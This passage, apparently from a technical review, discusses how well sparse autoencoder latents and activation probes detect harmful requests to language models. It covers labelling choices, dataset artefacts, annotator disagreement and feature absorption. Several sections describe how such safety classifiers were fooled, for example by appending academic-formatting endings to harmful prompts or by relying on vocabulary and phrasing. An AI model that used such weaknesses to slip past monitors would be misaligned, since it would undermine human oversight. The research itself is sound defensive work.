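Smith and colleagues labelled requests by intent, regardless of whether the model complied. Their harmless examples included requests to count the words in a harmful request, repeat it in capitals, suggest synonyms for its key words, or skip it in a numbered list of instructions. Someone labelling by topic would have marked all four as harmful, and a latent for violent subjects would then have scored much better.

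The operator's rules are a special case because they may not appear in the text the model reads. For example, a latent can reliably track a bank's ban on medical questions only if the ban is in the prompt or the model learned it in training.

A label for the request alone can also differ from a label for the request and reply together. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examines 6,000 prompts, 53% of them labelled malicious, and the replies of seven models. Only 509 prompts led any of the models to fail, and 18 led all seven to fail. When two people judged whole exchanges, their judgements matched the prompt labels 61% and 57% of the time, mainly because models had replied safely to malicious prompts. A dataset with one label for each whole exchange is therefore a poor source of labels for requests.

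### Does the model separate harm from refusal?

The choice between labelling harm and labelling refusal matters more if a model represents them along different directions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence of this in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last token of the whole input, which comes after markers that the chat format adds. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted had activations like those of other harmful requests. At the end of the input, their activations were more like those of accepted harmless requests. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern.

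The researchers computed a harmfulness direction from the difference in average activations at the end of the request, and a refusal direction in the same way at the end of the input. In Llama 2 the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one to the activations could make a model refuse harmless requests, so that test didn't distinguish them. The researchers then asked the model whether the request could cause harm, telling it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left most at "No".

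This is good evidence that the directions do different things. The evidence is weaker that models represent a request as harmful even when they comply with it. A classifier based on the activations at the end of the request detected 94% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 accepted, but only 59% of those that Llama 3 accepted and 55% of those that Qwen2 accepted.

Harm and refusal can be hard to tell apart in an ordinary safety dataset. Qwen2 refused 98% of the harmful requests from AdvBench. If a balanced dataset combined such requests with harmless ones that the model always accepts, a latent that tracked refusal perfectly would have a probe loss of 0.049 nats for the label "harmful", and nobody could tell from the score that it tracked refusal instead. The examples that separate the two concepts are successful jailbreaks and harmless requests that the model refuses. The choice of token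 also matters, because a probe placed at the end of the input is more likely to find refusal.

### When the labels follow the dataset

In an early version of the DeepMind experiment, one of the latents that best separated the harmless Alpaca prompts from the harmful HarmBench prompts appeared to fire on question marks. Smith and colleagues found that Alpaca contained questions, while the HarmBench prompts were all instructions. The datasets also had other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before running the experiment described earlier.

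Bricken and colleagues found a similar problem in their synthetic prompts about biological weapons. A latent with a large weight towards "harmless" fired on instructions for formatting academic papers, such as a word count and italics for headers. It fired on 10–15% of the prompts in three of the synthetic sets, and a strong majority of those prompts were harmless. When the researchers removed the latent and retrained the classifier, performance fell on most of the synthetic sets but not on the human-written one, as expected if the pattern came from how the synthetic prompts were written.

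They then wrote three endings that activated the latent strongly and attached each to 300 harmful prompts. The classifier on latents and the one on raw activations both now gave almost all of the 900 altered prompts a high probability of being harmless. The raw-activation classifier had therefore learned the same pattern.

Probes can also pick up the phrasing of harmful requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on whole activation vectors from three families of chat models, using one harmful and one harmless dataset at a time. They then had GPT-4o replace the content of the harmful requests but keep the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers called 63–92% of these harmless requests malicious. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the classifiers called at most 17% malicious.

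Vocabulary misled the classifiers as well. They raised false alarms on 40–80% of XSTest's safe requests with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 84–100% accuracy on the original datasets, mostly above 95%. On data like these, a high score from an activation probe is little evidence that it has found anything beyond vocabulary and phrasing.

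Wang and colleagues go further and conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. Their experiments don't establish this, because the training data had no harmless requests of the same form as the harmful ones, so the classifiers could fit it without separating phrasing from harm. When the DeepMind team added such examples and cleaned up the formatting, a dense probe did almost perfectly even on unfamiliar data. The two teams also used different measures. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, which can fall sharply when all the scores shift on a new dataset, even if harmful requests still score above harmless ones.

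The difference in phrasing could also explain some of the clustering that Zhao and colleagues observed. They took harmless requests from Alpaca and many of the harmful ones from AdvBench, whose requests are mostly instructions. Their refused harmless requests came from XSTest and are mostly questions, so they might resemble Alpaca prompts partly because of their form. The steering result is harder to explain this way, since a direction that encodes question phrasing wouldn't be expected to change a model's answer about whether a request could cause harm.

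A probe that works on new datasets may still not be detecting harm itself. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained probes on safety datasets, leaving one out each time, and added a short instruction after the user's message telling the model to classify it. On Llama 3.1 8B, asking for "malicious" or "benign" raised the average AUROC on the left-out malicious datasets by 3.8 points, and asking for the meaningless labels "A" or "B" raised it by 3.6. Adding an irrelevant fact about the ocean made no real difference. The improvement seems to come from asking the model to classify at all, and they explicitly decline to claim that their probe reads true harmfulness.

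### What wrong labels do to the score

Labelling by source also produces mistakes, because a collection of harmful requests can contain some harmless ones. Suppose that 10% of the recorded labels in a balanced dataset are wrong, equally often in both classes. A latent that tracks the true concept perfectly matches only 90% of the recorded labels, so its probe loss is

$$-0.9\ln 0.9-0.1\ln 0.1=0.325\text{ nats}$$

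A latent for formatting that matches 95% of the recorded labels has a loss of 0.199 nats. This is much lower than the other latent's loss, even though the other latent is perfect.

This can happen only if the label errors are correlated with the formatting. If the errors were independent of everything in the text, no latent could match more than 90% of the recorded labels except by luck. A formatting latent that matched 95% of the true labels would match $0.95\times0.9+0.05\times0.1=86\%$ of the recorded ones, while a latent that matched every true label would match 90%. But if researchers label by source and each source has its own style, the formatting can match the recorded labels better than the true labels do. The table assumes that, within each source, the label errors are unrelated to the formatting.

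| How the errors arise | Latent | Matches true labels | Matches recorded labels | Probe loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Perfect | 100% | 90% | 0.325 |
| At random | Formatting | 95% | 86% | 0.405 |
| Labelling by source | Perfect | 100% | 90% | 0.325 |
| Labelling by source | Formatting | 86% | 95% | 0.199 |

Random label errors raise the loss of every useful latent, but the best one still has the lowest loss. Errors that depend on the source can give a bad latent the lowest loss. Collecting more data from the same sources won't fix this, but correcting the labels of a test set will. If researchers fit both probes to the faulty labels from the two sources and score them on corrected labels, the loss is 0.105 nats for the perfect latent and 0.464 nats for the formatting latent.

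Kantamneni and colleagues found wrong labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent from an SAE with a million latents seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, though its AUROC was only 0.76. Many of the sentences that it fired on but CoLA labelled grammatical were in fact ungrammatical. The researchers then had three language models judge 1,000 sentences and took the majority vote as the correct answer. By that standard, 25% of the labels were wrong, compared with the 13% that CoLA's creators had found with native speakers.

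The original labels, the latent, a 128-latent probe and a dense probe all agreed with the majority vote about equally often. On the sentences with wrong labels, the single latent did best and the dense probe worst, but since their overall accuracy was about the same, the latent must have done somewhat worse than the probes on the other sentences. The latent and the three judges also come from language models, which may resemble each other, and differ from people, in how they classify grammar. Still, when a latent is about as accurate as the labels, there is good reason to doubt that a mediocre probe loss means a mediocre latent. With balanced classes and random errors, a perfect latent would have a probe loss of 0.386 nats if 13% of the labels were wrong, and 0.562 if 25% were.

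### How much do annotators disagree?

Grammar has native speakers to appeal to. For safety, people may disagree even after thinking carefully. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed share of matching labels $p_o$ with the share $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, the two human judges agreed on 92.6% of the exchanges. One marked 161 exchanges as harmful and the other marked 103. Because both considered most exchanges safe, they would have agreed on about 78% by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.66. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works for several annotators and for graded scales. On both measures, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

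How well annotators agree depends greatly on the material. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), seventeen annotators agreed well when rating the harmfulness of models' responses on a five-point scale. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) uses borderline prompts, chosen from cases that a strong safety classifier got wrong. *DisaBench* (2026) covers harms to disabled people, including pity and erasure as well as physical harm.

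| Source | What people judged | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* | Responses | Alpha | 0.80 |
| *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* | Exchanges | Kappa | 0.66 |
| *DisaBench* | Prompts | Alpha | 0.63 |
| *Paved with True Intents* | Borderline prompts | Kappa | 0.55 |
| *DisaBench* | Responses | Mean kappa | 0.31 |

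The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the scales and the shares of harmful examples differ, but they make it hard to defend treating one person's labels as the truth. In DisaBench, annotators disputed 27% of the responses. If two annotators disagreed on 27% of the examples in a balanced dataset, equally often in each direction, a latent that exactly reproduced one annotator's labels would have a probe loss of 0.583 nats on the other's, compared with 0.693 for guessing.

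How to handle disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish annotators who misunderstand the task, rules that are open to interpretation, and differences in values. An annotator who judges a whole conversation when told to judge only the reply needs better training. A ban on "offensive language" that doesn't say whether quoting it in a lesson is a breach needs clearer wording. Better training and clearer rules won't settle a disagreement about values, and a majority vote hides which of these problems is present.

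DisaBench's four annotators ranked the categories of harm almost identically, but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. They seem to have had much the same concept but differed on how bad something must be before it counts as harmful. A latent with graded values could match all four annotators if researchers fit a separate probe to each one's labels. Pooling the labels would make the same latent look worse.

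Better labels can help with the borderline cases. In *Paved with True Intents*, replacing WildGuardMix's original labels with new human ones raised a safety classifier's average F1 score on held-out data from 0.800 to 0.811. Adding human-written descriptions of the user's intent raised it to 0.822. These are small gains for a lot of work, though the descriptions also make it easier to see which meaning of "unsafe" an annotator had in mind.

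### One broad label or several narrow ones

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind found no good single latent for harmful intent. They consider whether this might be because the concept is fuzzy and depends heavily on the values of whoever labels it or writes the labelling rules, but point out that it would then be surprising that a dense probe generalised so well. A broad label may instead combine several clearer concepts. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varied with the kind of harm, while refusal directions were more alike, so a single latent might be easier to find for refusal than for harm.

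Suppose there are four equally common kinds of unsafe request, and an SAE has a perfect latent for each. On a balanced dataset with the single label "unsafe", each of these latents would have a probe loss of 0.598 nats. If each kind had a separate label, each latent would have a loss of practically zero on its own label.

Narrow labels can also be easier to apply consistently. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of model safety in South Asian languages, agreement between people and a GPT-4o judge ranged from a kappa of 0.56 for ambiguous prompts to 0.71 for harmful instructions. But annotators can still disagree on narrow labels. The DisaBench annotators had a kappa of 0.09 on responses that might express pity.

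A narrow label also makes it easier for a latent to score well by tracking only the topic. If every unsafe request in a category is about pathogens and none of the safe ones are, a latent for microbiology will score perfectly. Each category therefore needs harmless requests on the same subject, such as a student's question about how a disease spreads. Scores for the broad and narrow labels are worth reporting together, because a poor score on the broad label with good scores on the narrow ones suggests that the concept is spread over several latents.

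### Choosing examples and checking the winner

Harmless examples need at least as much care as harmful ones. Oesterling and colleagues observe that describing what makes a text unsafe is easier than listing everything that makes it safe. This may be why researchers so often fill the safe class with whatever ordinary requests are at hand. Matched pairs of harmful and harmless examples are better. The DeepMind experiment kept the wording and changed the task, which penalises latents that respond to vocabulary. Wang and colleagues kept the sentence structure and changed the harmful part, which penalises latents that respond to phrasing.

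Editing can introduce other differences between the classes. "How to make a bread" is slightly odd English, and a latent for odd English could separate the edited requests from the originals. Having people write some of the pairs would help, as would making the same sort of edit to both classes. A classifier that only counts words is a quick check to run before any work with an SAE. If it predicts the labels almost perfectly, the dataset can't be used to distinguish a latent for harm from one for vocabulary.

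A concept also needs several datasets, preferably with safe and unsafe examples in each, and at least one must play no part in choosing the latent. If a source has only malicious prompts, researchers can compare them with the same pool of benign prompts every time, as David and Fomin did. Even with mixed datasets, Fomin's dense probe did worse when the dataset it was tested on was absent from its training data, by an average of 12.5 percentage points across five datasets.

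Anyone reporting a probe loss for a disputed concept should also have at least two people label a sample of the examples, and publish their agreement for each category. The loss from predicting one person's labels from the other's is a useful baseline. If the best latent has a loss of 0.6 nats and the second person's labels predict the first's no better, that loss is weak evidence against the SAE.

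Finally, someone should read the texts on which the best-scoring latent fires. Doing this revealed the question-mark and academic-formatting problems, and Smith and colleagues are not sure that they would have noticed theirs with dense probes alone. But such problems can also be found without an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a dense probe for ChatGPT's writing over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation, the same artefact that a latent had revealed. An ordinary logistic regression also identified wrongly labelled sentences in CoLA.

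Latents do have some advantages here. Public databases already describe many of them, and if a dataset has several artefacts, each may have its own latent, whereas a dense probe combines them in one direction. Bricken and colleagues also tried to fool their classifiers with phrases found through raw activations, mostly polite thanks, and these worked far less well than the academic endings. But they searched individual entries of the activation vector, which is a weaker method than looking at what activates the whole probe.

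When an inspection finds an artefact, the remedy is to fix the data, because deleting the latent is not enough. On Llama 3.1 8B, Fomin found that 14 of the 50 most influential latents had weights that fell by at least half, or changed sign, when one of the datasets was left out of the training data. Setting all 14 to zero changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other latents carried much the same information.

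## Why can a model represent a concept that no single latent carries?

Fomin's probe hardly changed when he removed 14 influential latents, because others carried much the same information. In the DeepMind experiment, a dense probe on the model's activations detected harmful intent almost perfectly, while no single latent did nearly as well. An SAE can produce this gap by splitting a concept across several latents, by learning a latent that doesn't activate on some cases, or by having no latent for the concept. The gap can also arise when a human concept isn't a single unit in the model.

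### How common is the gap?

Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with probes on raw activations for all 113 of their datasets. They used Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. They expected latents to help most under difficult conditions, so they tried four of these as well as ordinary ones:

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Effect of using SAE probes |
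|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain on average |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain on average |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful gain on average |
| Covariate shift | Test examples translated or otherwise altered, on 8 datasets | Often worse |

For ordinary, scarce and imbalanced data, the researchers tried five methods on raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and kept the one with the best validation score, as a researcher might in practice. They then added SAE probes to the options and checked whether the test score rose. With ordinary data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Validation scores are misleading when labels are noisy or the test data differ from the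 training data, so in those conditions the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

Most of these SAE probes use 16 or 128 latents, so limiting a probe to one latent doesn't fully explain the gap. Still, one latent is sometimes enough. A latent that fires on Italian subjects had an AUROC of 0.989 for classifying whether a place is in Italy.

SAE latents can track concepts imperfectly even when every concept is a direction in the activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) showed this in *SynthSAEBench*, using artificial activations from a generator that makes every concept linear, which Chanin also used in his audit. The common defence that language models may not represent every concept as a direction therefore doesn't apply to these results. They trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents each, matched every latent to the closest true direction, and measured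 how well the latent's firing predicted that direction's presence. The best type, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regressions on the same activations averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent directions. If precision and recall are equal, the latents miss about 12% of occurrences and the regressions miss less than 3%.

Unlike the SAEs, the regressions had labels. They also learned their thresholds, whereas a latent counted as firing whenever its value was above zero, so a single-latent probe might close part of the gap. Still, the experiment shows that SAEs can do clearly worse than dense probes even when all the concepts are linear. It can't show how much of the gap in a real model has the same cause, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how many directions a real model uses or how strongly those directions are correlated.

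### One concept, several latents

Feature splitting can make a probe loss look terrible when the SAE has captured the concept completely. Suppose half the requests in a dataset are unsafe, and an SAE has five latents that each fire on a different fifth of the unsafe requests and never on a safe one. Any one of them is on for 10% of all requests, and those are all unsafe. Of the remaining 90%, four in nine are unsafe, so the best single-latent probe predicts 0.444 for them. Its average loss is

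$$0.1\times 0+0.9\times\big(-0.444\ln 0.444-0.556\ln 0.556\big)=0.618\text{ nats}$$

Guessing gives a probe loss of 0.693. The latent never fires on a safe request, but its probe loss is close to that of a latent unrelated to safety. The table gives the scores for probes that use more of the five latents. For F1, a request counts as unsafe if any latent in the probe fires.

| Latents in the probe | Unsafe requests covered | F1 | AUROC | Loss (nats) |
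|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.618 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.529 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.419 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| 5 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The first latent lowers the loss by 0.075 nats and the fifth by 0.270. A researcher who stopped after two latents because they had helped so little would miss most of the improvement. The best single-latent loss rises as the concept is split more finely, from 0.477 nats with an even split over two latents to 0.657 with ten and 0.675 with twenty.

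This kind of splitting occurs in real SAEs. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that indicate a word's first letter, mainly in Gemma Scope SAEs. In one SAE, they found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". To detect splits automatically, they added latents to a k-sparse probe one at a time and counted a split whenever F1 rose by more than 0.03. They chose this threshold after seeing real splits raise F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs.

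*Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same test and counts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4. None of the five latents in the example would qualify, although together their F1 is 1. The 0.03 rule can also miss very fine splitting. If a concept is split evenly over 66 or more latents with no false positives, adding any one of them raises F1 by less than 0.03.

Chanin and colleagues don't think splitting is necessarily a problem, because the separate latents are still easy to identify and may be more useful than a single broad one. That seems right for unsafe requests too, since a k-sparse probe could combine the latents if we needed a single alarm.

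### A latent with holes in it

Absorption is harder to deal with, because the latent appears to match the concept but fails on particular cases. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to fire on words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", but a different latent, which fires on variants of that word, did.

The sparsity rule rewards this arrangement. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The activation for "short" is then $s+t$. An SAE can represent it in two ways:

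| | "Starts with S" latent | "Short" latent | Latents active on "short" | L1 penalty on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | Fires and writes $s$ | Fires and writes $t$ | 2 | $1+1=2$ |
| With absorption | Stays silent | Fires and writes $s+t$ | 1 | $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$ |

The reconstruction is perfect either way, so the cheaper arrangement has the lower training loss. (The penalty is $\sqrt2$ because decoder directions have length 1, so the latent needs a value of $\sqrt2$ to write $s+t$.) To keep the general latent silent on "short", the encoder can read it along $s-t$. Its pre-activation is then 1 on other words that start with S, but on "short" it is

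$$(s+t)\cdot(s-t)=1-1=0$$

It also has this value on a word that doesn't start with S, so in this simple case a probe on the pre-activation can't recover the missing word by lowering the threshold.

Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on four artificial directions to test the explanation. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one direction occurred only together with a more common one, the latent for the common direction did not activate whenever the rarer one was present.

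They also checked whether the "short" latent in the Gemma Scope SAE had taken over the role of the general latent. Its component along the "starts with S" direction was only about a fifth as large as the general latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly. Setting it to zero hurt the model's ability to give the first letter of "short" far more than zeroing any other latent did. After they removed its component along the "starts with S" direction, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the model used the first-letter information and that the SAE had moved it to an unexpected latent.

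They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, since it includes only cases where the general latents don't activate at all and one other latent clearly dominates. Widening an SAE, the obvious remedy for missing concepts, makes this problem worse.

Suppose an SAE has a general latent for unsafe requests, but narrower latents have absorbed a fifth of the cases. The general latent's probe loss rises from zero to 0.270 nats, the same as for four of the five latents in the earlier example. Awkwardly, the cases it misses would belong to the more common kinds of harm, because a kind of harm has to appear often enough in the SAE's training data to get its own latent before that latent can absorb anything. But Chanin and colleagues measured absorption only for spelling, and it could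 be more or less common for harmful intent.

### Concepts the SAE never learned

An SAE may also have no latent for a concept, and then much of the concept's contribution to the activation ends up in the reconstruction error. The DeepMind and Anthropic experiments both showed signs of such losses, though in the DeepMind experiment a probe on the reconstruction still classified familiar requests almost perfectly.

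*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compares a linear classifier with combinations of SAE latents on Imagenette, a small collection of photographs. The linear classifier, trained on the original representation, had an F1 of 0.998. The best combinations of latents reached 0.897 for a TopK SAE and 0.752 for a ReLU SAE. These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap, because the linear classifier used more label information and its F1 was measured on its own training data.

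A missing latent can also distort the ones that the SAE does have. Suppose there is a latent for direction A but none for direction B, and B is present 60% of the times that A is. If the latent writes only A, the average squared error due to B is 0.6 whenever A is present. If it writes A plus 0.6 times B, the error falls to

$$0.6\times(1-0.6)^2+0.4\times0.6^2=0.24$$

Training therefore favours a latent that mixes the two and has a cosine similarity to A of only 0.86. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider such mixing one of the main failures of current SAEs. They gave theirs a quarter as many latents as true directions because they assume that SAEs for language models are always too narrow as well.

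A poor result could be the fault of the encoder, which decides when latents fire, or of the decoder directions. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, separated the two on artificial activations. They kept a trained SAE's decoder but replaced its encoder with a search that finds the best latent values afresh for each activation (leaving out the decoder's constant):

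$$\min_z\;\tfrac12\lVert x-W_{\text{dec}}\,z\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i|z_i|$$

The search did not meaningfully improve recovery of the true concepts when it used the SAE's directions. When it used the true directions instead, a probe on the resulting values was about 97% accurate on combinations of concepts left out of the training data, even with 10,000 concepts. The main problem was therefore the SAE's directions, which a better encoder alone would not have fixed.

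On real activations, the possible gain looks smaller. A new set of directions was learned for Gemma-2-2B without an SAE encoder, and the search was used to find the latent values. Probes on these values averaged 95.8% accuracy over eight text-classification datasets, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for a dense probe. All three were already accurate, and none was limited to a single latent, so the result is weak evidence of how well individual concepts match individual latents.

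### Four explanations for harmful intent

Smith and colleagues had assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and that each of these had its own latent or small group of latents. After their disappointing results, they listed four ways this could have gone wrong. The right-hand column gives an observation that would favour each explanation over the others.

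| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent is not a simple function of a few of the model's concepts | Single latents do well on narrow labels such as fraud or poisoning, but the broad label needs many latents even in better SAEs |
| The SAE learned the relevant concepts badly | On narrow labels, latents miss cases that a dense probe catches, and ablation shows that other latents have taken them over |
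| Some of the relevant concepts are missing from the SAE | The part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild predicts the narrow labels better than the latents do |
| The SAE has latents for spurious patterns as well as for real ones | Probes do well on familiar data and badly on new data, and removing the suspicious latents closes most of the gap |

A single latent may be unable to represent even a simple function of two concepts. Suppose an SAE has a perfect latent for dangerous subjects and another for tasks about the text itself, such as counting its words. A request is harmful if the first latent fires and the second doesn't. Let half the requests be harmful, a quarter be ordinary harmless ones, and a quarter ask for a word count of a dangerous text. Either latent alone has a probe loss of 0.477 nats, but a probe on both separates the classes perfectly by giving the second a negative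 weight. The SAE is not at fault in this example. Under Smith and colleagues' first explanation, which is more pessimistic, even a few perfect latents would not be enough.

Spurious patterns can't explain why the DeepMind team's single latents failed to fit even the training set, because a latent for such a pattern should do well there. Spurious patterns could explain why the probes with about 20 latents fitted the training set but did worse on unfamiliar requests. However, the team had already used latents to find and remove formatting differences from the data, which should have reduced the problem.

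Kantamneni and colleagues tested a similar explanation on three datasets where SAE probes did badly on altered examples. They had a language model rank eight latents by relevance, using written descriptions of each, and removed the least relevant ones. On two datasets, keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on altered examples by 0.024 and 0.052. They concluded that the task in the third dataset needed all eight. The gains were much smaller than the drop the researchers were trying to explain.

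One of the datasets showed another problem, a latent that was narrower than the concept the researchers wanted. The task was to decide whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room", and the best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French. The latent wasn't spurious, since it did respond to living rooms, but it didn't fire at all on the French phrase.

Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap to the dense probe. The language model and the labels stayed the same, so at least part of the gap probably came from the SAE's training, which supports the first explanation. The other half is harder to attribute, because the fine-tuned SAE may still have learned the relevant concepts badly, and Smith and colleagues didn't score latents on narrower kinds of harm. They guess that several of the explanations are true at once.

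It matters in practice which explanation is the main one, because better training could fix concepts that are missing or badly learned. But if harmful intent is not a simple function of the model's concepts, even a perfect SAE would have no good latent for it. Smith and colleagues point out that this would also be a serious limitation, since harmful intent is the sort of concept people want to find.

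### Does a bad score count against the SAE?

A latent may have a high probe loss because it follows the model's own notion of harm, which differs from the one in the labels. A small difference between the two notions isn't enough to explain a large loss. If a latent tracked the model's notion perfectly and that notion agreed with balanced labels 98% of the time, the probe loss would be only 0.098 nats. A loss of 0.5 nats would require disagreement on about a fifth of the requests. If this explanation is right, there should be many requests on which the model and the labels disagree, and the latent should match the model on them. A fairer test would be whether the latent predicts what the model does next, such as refusing, better than it predicts the human labels.

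Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) came close to such a test in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They used latents to predict whether the chat version of Gemma 2 9B would answer factual questions correctly, and the latents generally did better than raw activations. But latents from the much smaller 2B model did nearly as well as the 9B model's own, and sometimes better. The probes may therefore have detected a property of the questions, such as difficulty, rather than the larger model's concepts.

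The same study reports positive results on jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text, with average F1 scores above 0.8. For each text, Gallifant and colleagues summed each latent's values over all the tokens, recorded whether each total exceeded 1, and fitted a logistic regression to the resulting binary values for all the latents. They compared this with a dense probe on the last token and a classifier based on word counts. Kantamneni and colleagues criticised the comparison because neither baseline used activations from the whole text. They also tried reducing latents to on or off, but it didn't help significantly.

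When Gallifant and colleagues trained on one language and tested on another, using all the latents gave the best individual scores, but small groups chosen by mean difference did better on average. These favourable results suggest that a few dozen latents may transfer more reliably than thousands, but they don't suggest that one latent was enough.

Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, presents a stronger case for latents in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). The paper describes a system for finding names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to the Japanese company Rakuten's AI agents. The researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B alongside the main model and used probes to classify each token from Llama's raw activations or its SAE latents. For privacy reasons, they had to train the probes on synthetic messages, but could test them on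 real ones. The SAE probes found more of the personal data than any probe on raw activations, including ones that learned which tokens to read. Their performance also dropped less from synthetic to real messages, and Rakuten then deployed them.

Goodfire argues that earlier tests underestimated latents by using well-defined tasks, clean labels and test data much like the training data. This is only partly fair, since Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half of their training labels and the DeepMind team tested on unfamiliar jailbreaks, and neither found the expected advantage for latents. Goodfire's result is still hard to dismiss, because many companies face the problem of moving from synthetic to real messages, and the researchers tuned the competing probes extensively.

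This result supports only limited conclusions. The SAE probes did not beat raw activations on English-only data, and a small language model fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes on one measure and beat them on another. The SAE probe was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can use many latents, so it could work very well even if every type of personal data were split over dozens of latents.

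Goodfire suggests that its SAE may have transferred better because it was fairly narrow, with 32,768 latents, and so split concepts less. Kantamneni and colleagues found that width made little difference to SAE probes, but they compared widths under ordinary conditions, where splitting harms a probe that can use many latents less. A more direct test would be to train SAEs of several widths on the same data and compare them on real messages.

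## Can training without labels produce latents for high-level concepts?

A narrow SAE splits concepts less, but it has room for fewer of them. Several groups have instead changed the training loss so that a wide SAE keeps general latents alongside specific ones. Without labels, the loss has to identify general concepts by some other property, such as how much they help a small set of latents reconstruct the activation, or how long they persist in a text.

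### Why ordinary training favours narrow latents

Suppose a model has a direction $h$ for "harmful" and a direction $w$ for "weapons", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. Of 100 requests, 20 are harmful, and 8 of those are about weapons. Leaving out everything else in the activations, the weapons requests have the activation $h+w$ and the other harmful requests have $h$. An SAE with two latents can represent them in two ways:

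| | General latent fires on | Weapons latent writes | Active latents, summed over the requests | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 20 requests | $w$ | 28 | 0 |
| Weapons requests absorbed | 12 requests | $h+w$ | 20 | 0 |

The second arrangement is the absorption described earlier. It uses eight fewer activations than the first without making reconstruction worse. In an SAE with a fixed L0, other latents can use those eight activations to reduce the error elsewhere, so the training loss falls. But the general latent now misses 40% of the harmful requests, so its probe loss is no longer zero.

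If every kind of harm has its own latent, the general harm latent may disappear. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes another distortion, in which an SAE merges unrelated concepts that occur together. A single latent for "red triangle" requires one fewer activation than separate latents for "red" and "triangle". Similarly, an SAE could learn a latent for weapons requests in French.

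A general latent can sometimes be the cheaper option. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when a single shared latent costs less than several specific ones. Suppose $k$ related concepts are present at once, each consisting of a shared direction plus a part of its own with squared length $\alpha^2$, and each active latent costs $\lambda$. Using $k$ specific latents costs $\lambda k$. Using only the shared latent costs $\lambda$ for the latent and $\alpha^2k$ for the parts it leaves out. The shared latent is therefore cheaper when

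$$\lambda>\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}$$

In all 30 settings tested on artificial data, the switch came within 15% of this value. With $k=1$, using the shared latent never gives a lower training loss, however high $\lambda$ is. For a request that involves only one kind of harm, replacing the specific latent with a general one therefore does not lower the SAE's training loss.

### Matryoshka SAEs

The Matryoshka SAEs in Chanin's audit come from Bussmann and colleagues. Their loss adds up the errors of the nested reconstructions, each of which uses only the first $m$ latents. If $\mathcal M$ is the set of sizes $m$, the loss is

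$$\mathcal L=\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\left\lVert x-\big(W_{\text{dec}}^{(1:m)}z_{1:m}+b_{\text{dec}}\big)\right\rVert^2$$

plus a small term that revives latents that have stopped firing. For their main experiment, they used 65,536 latents and five sizes: 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. A latent among the first 2,048 contributes to all five reconstructions, while one in the last group contributes only to the fifth.

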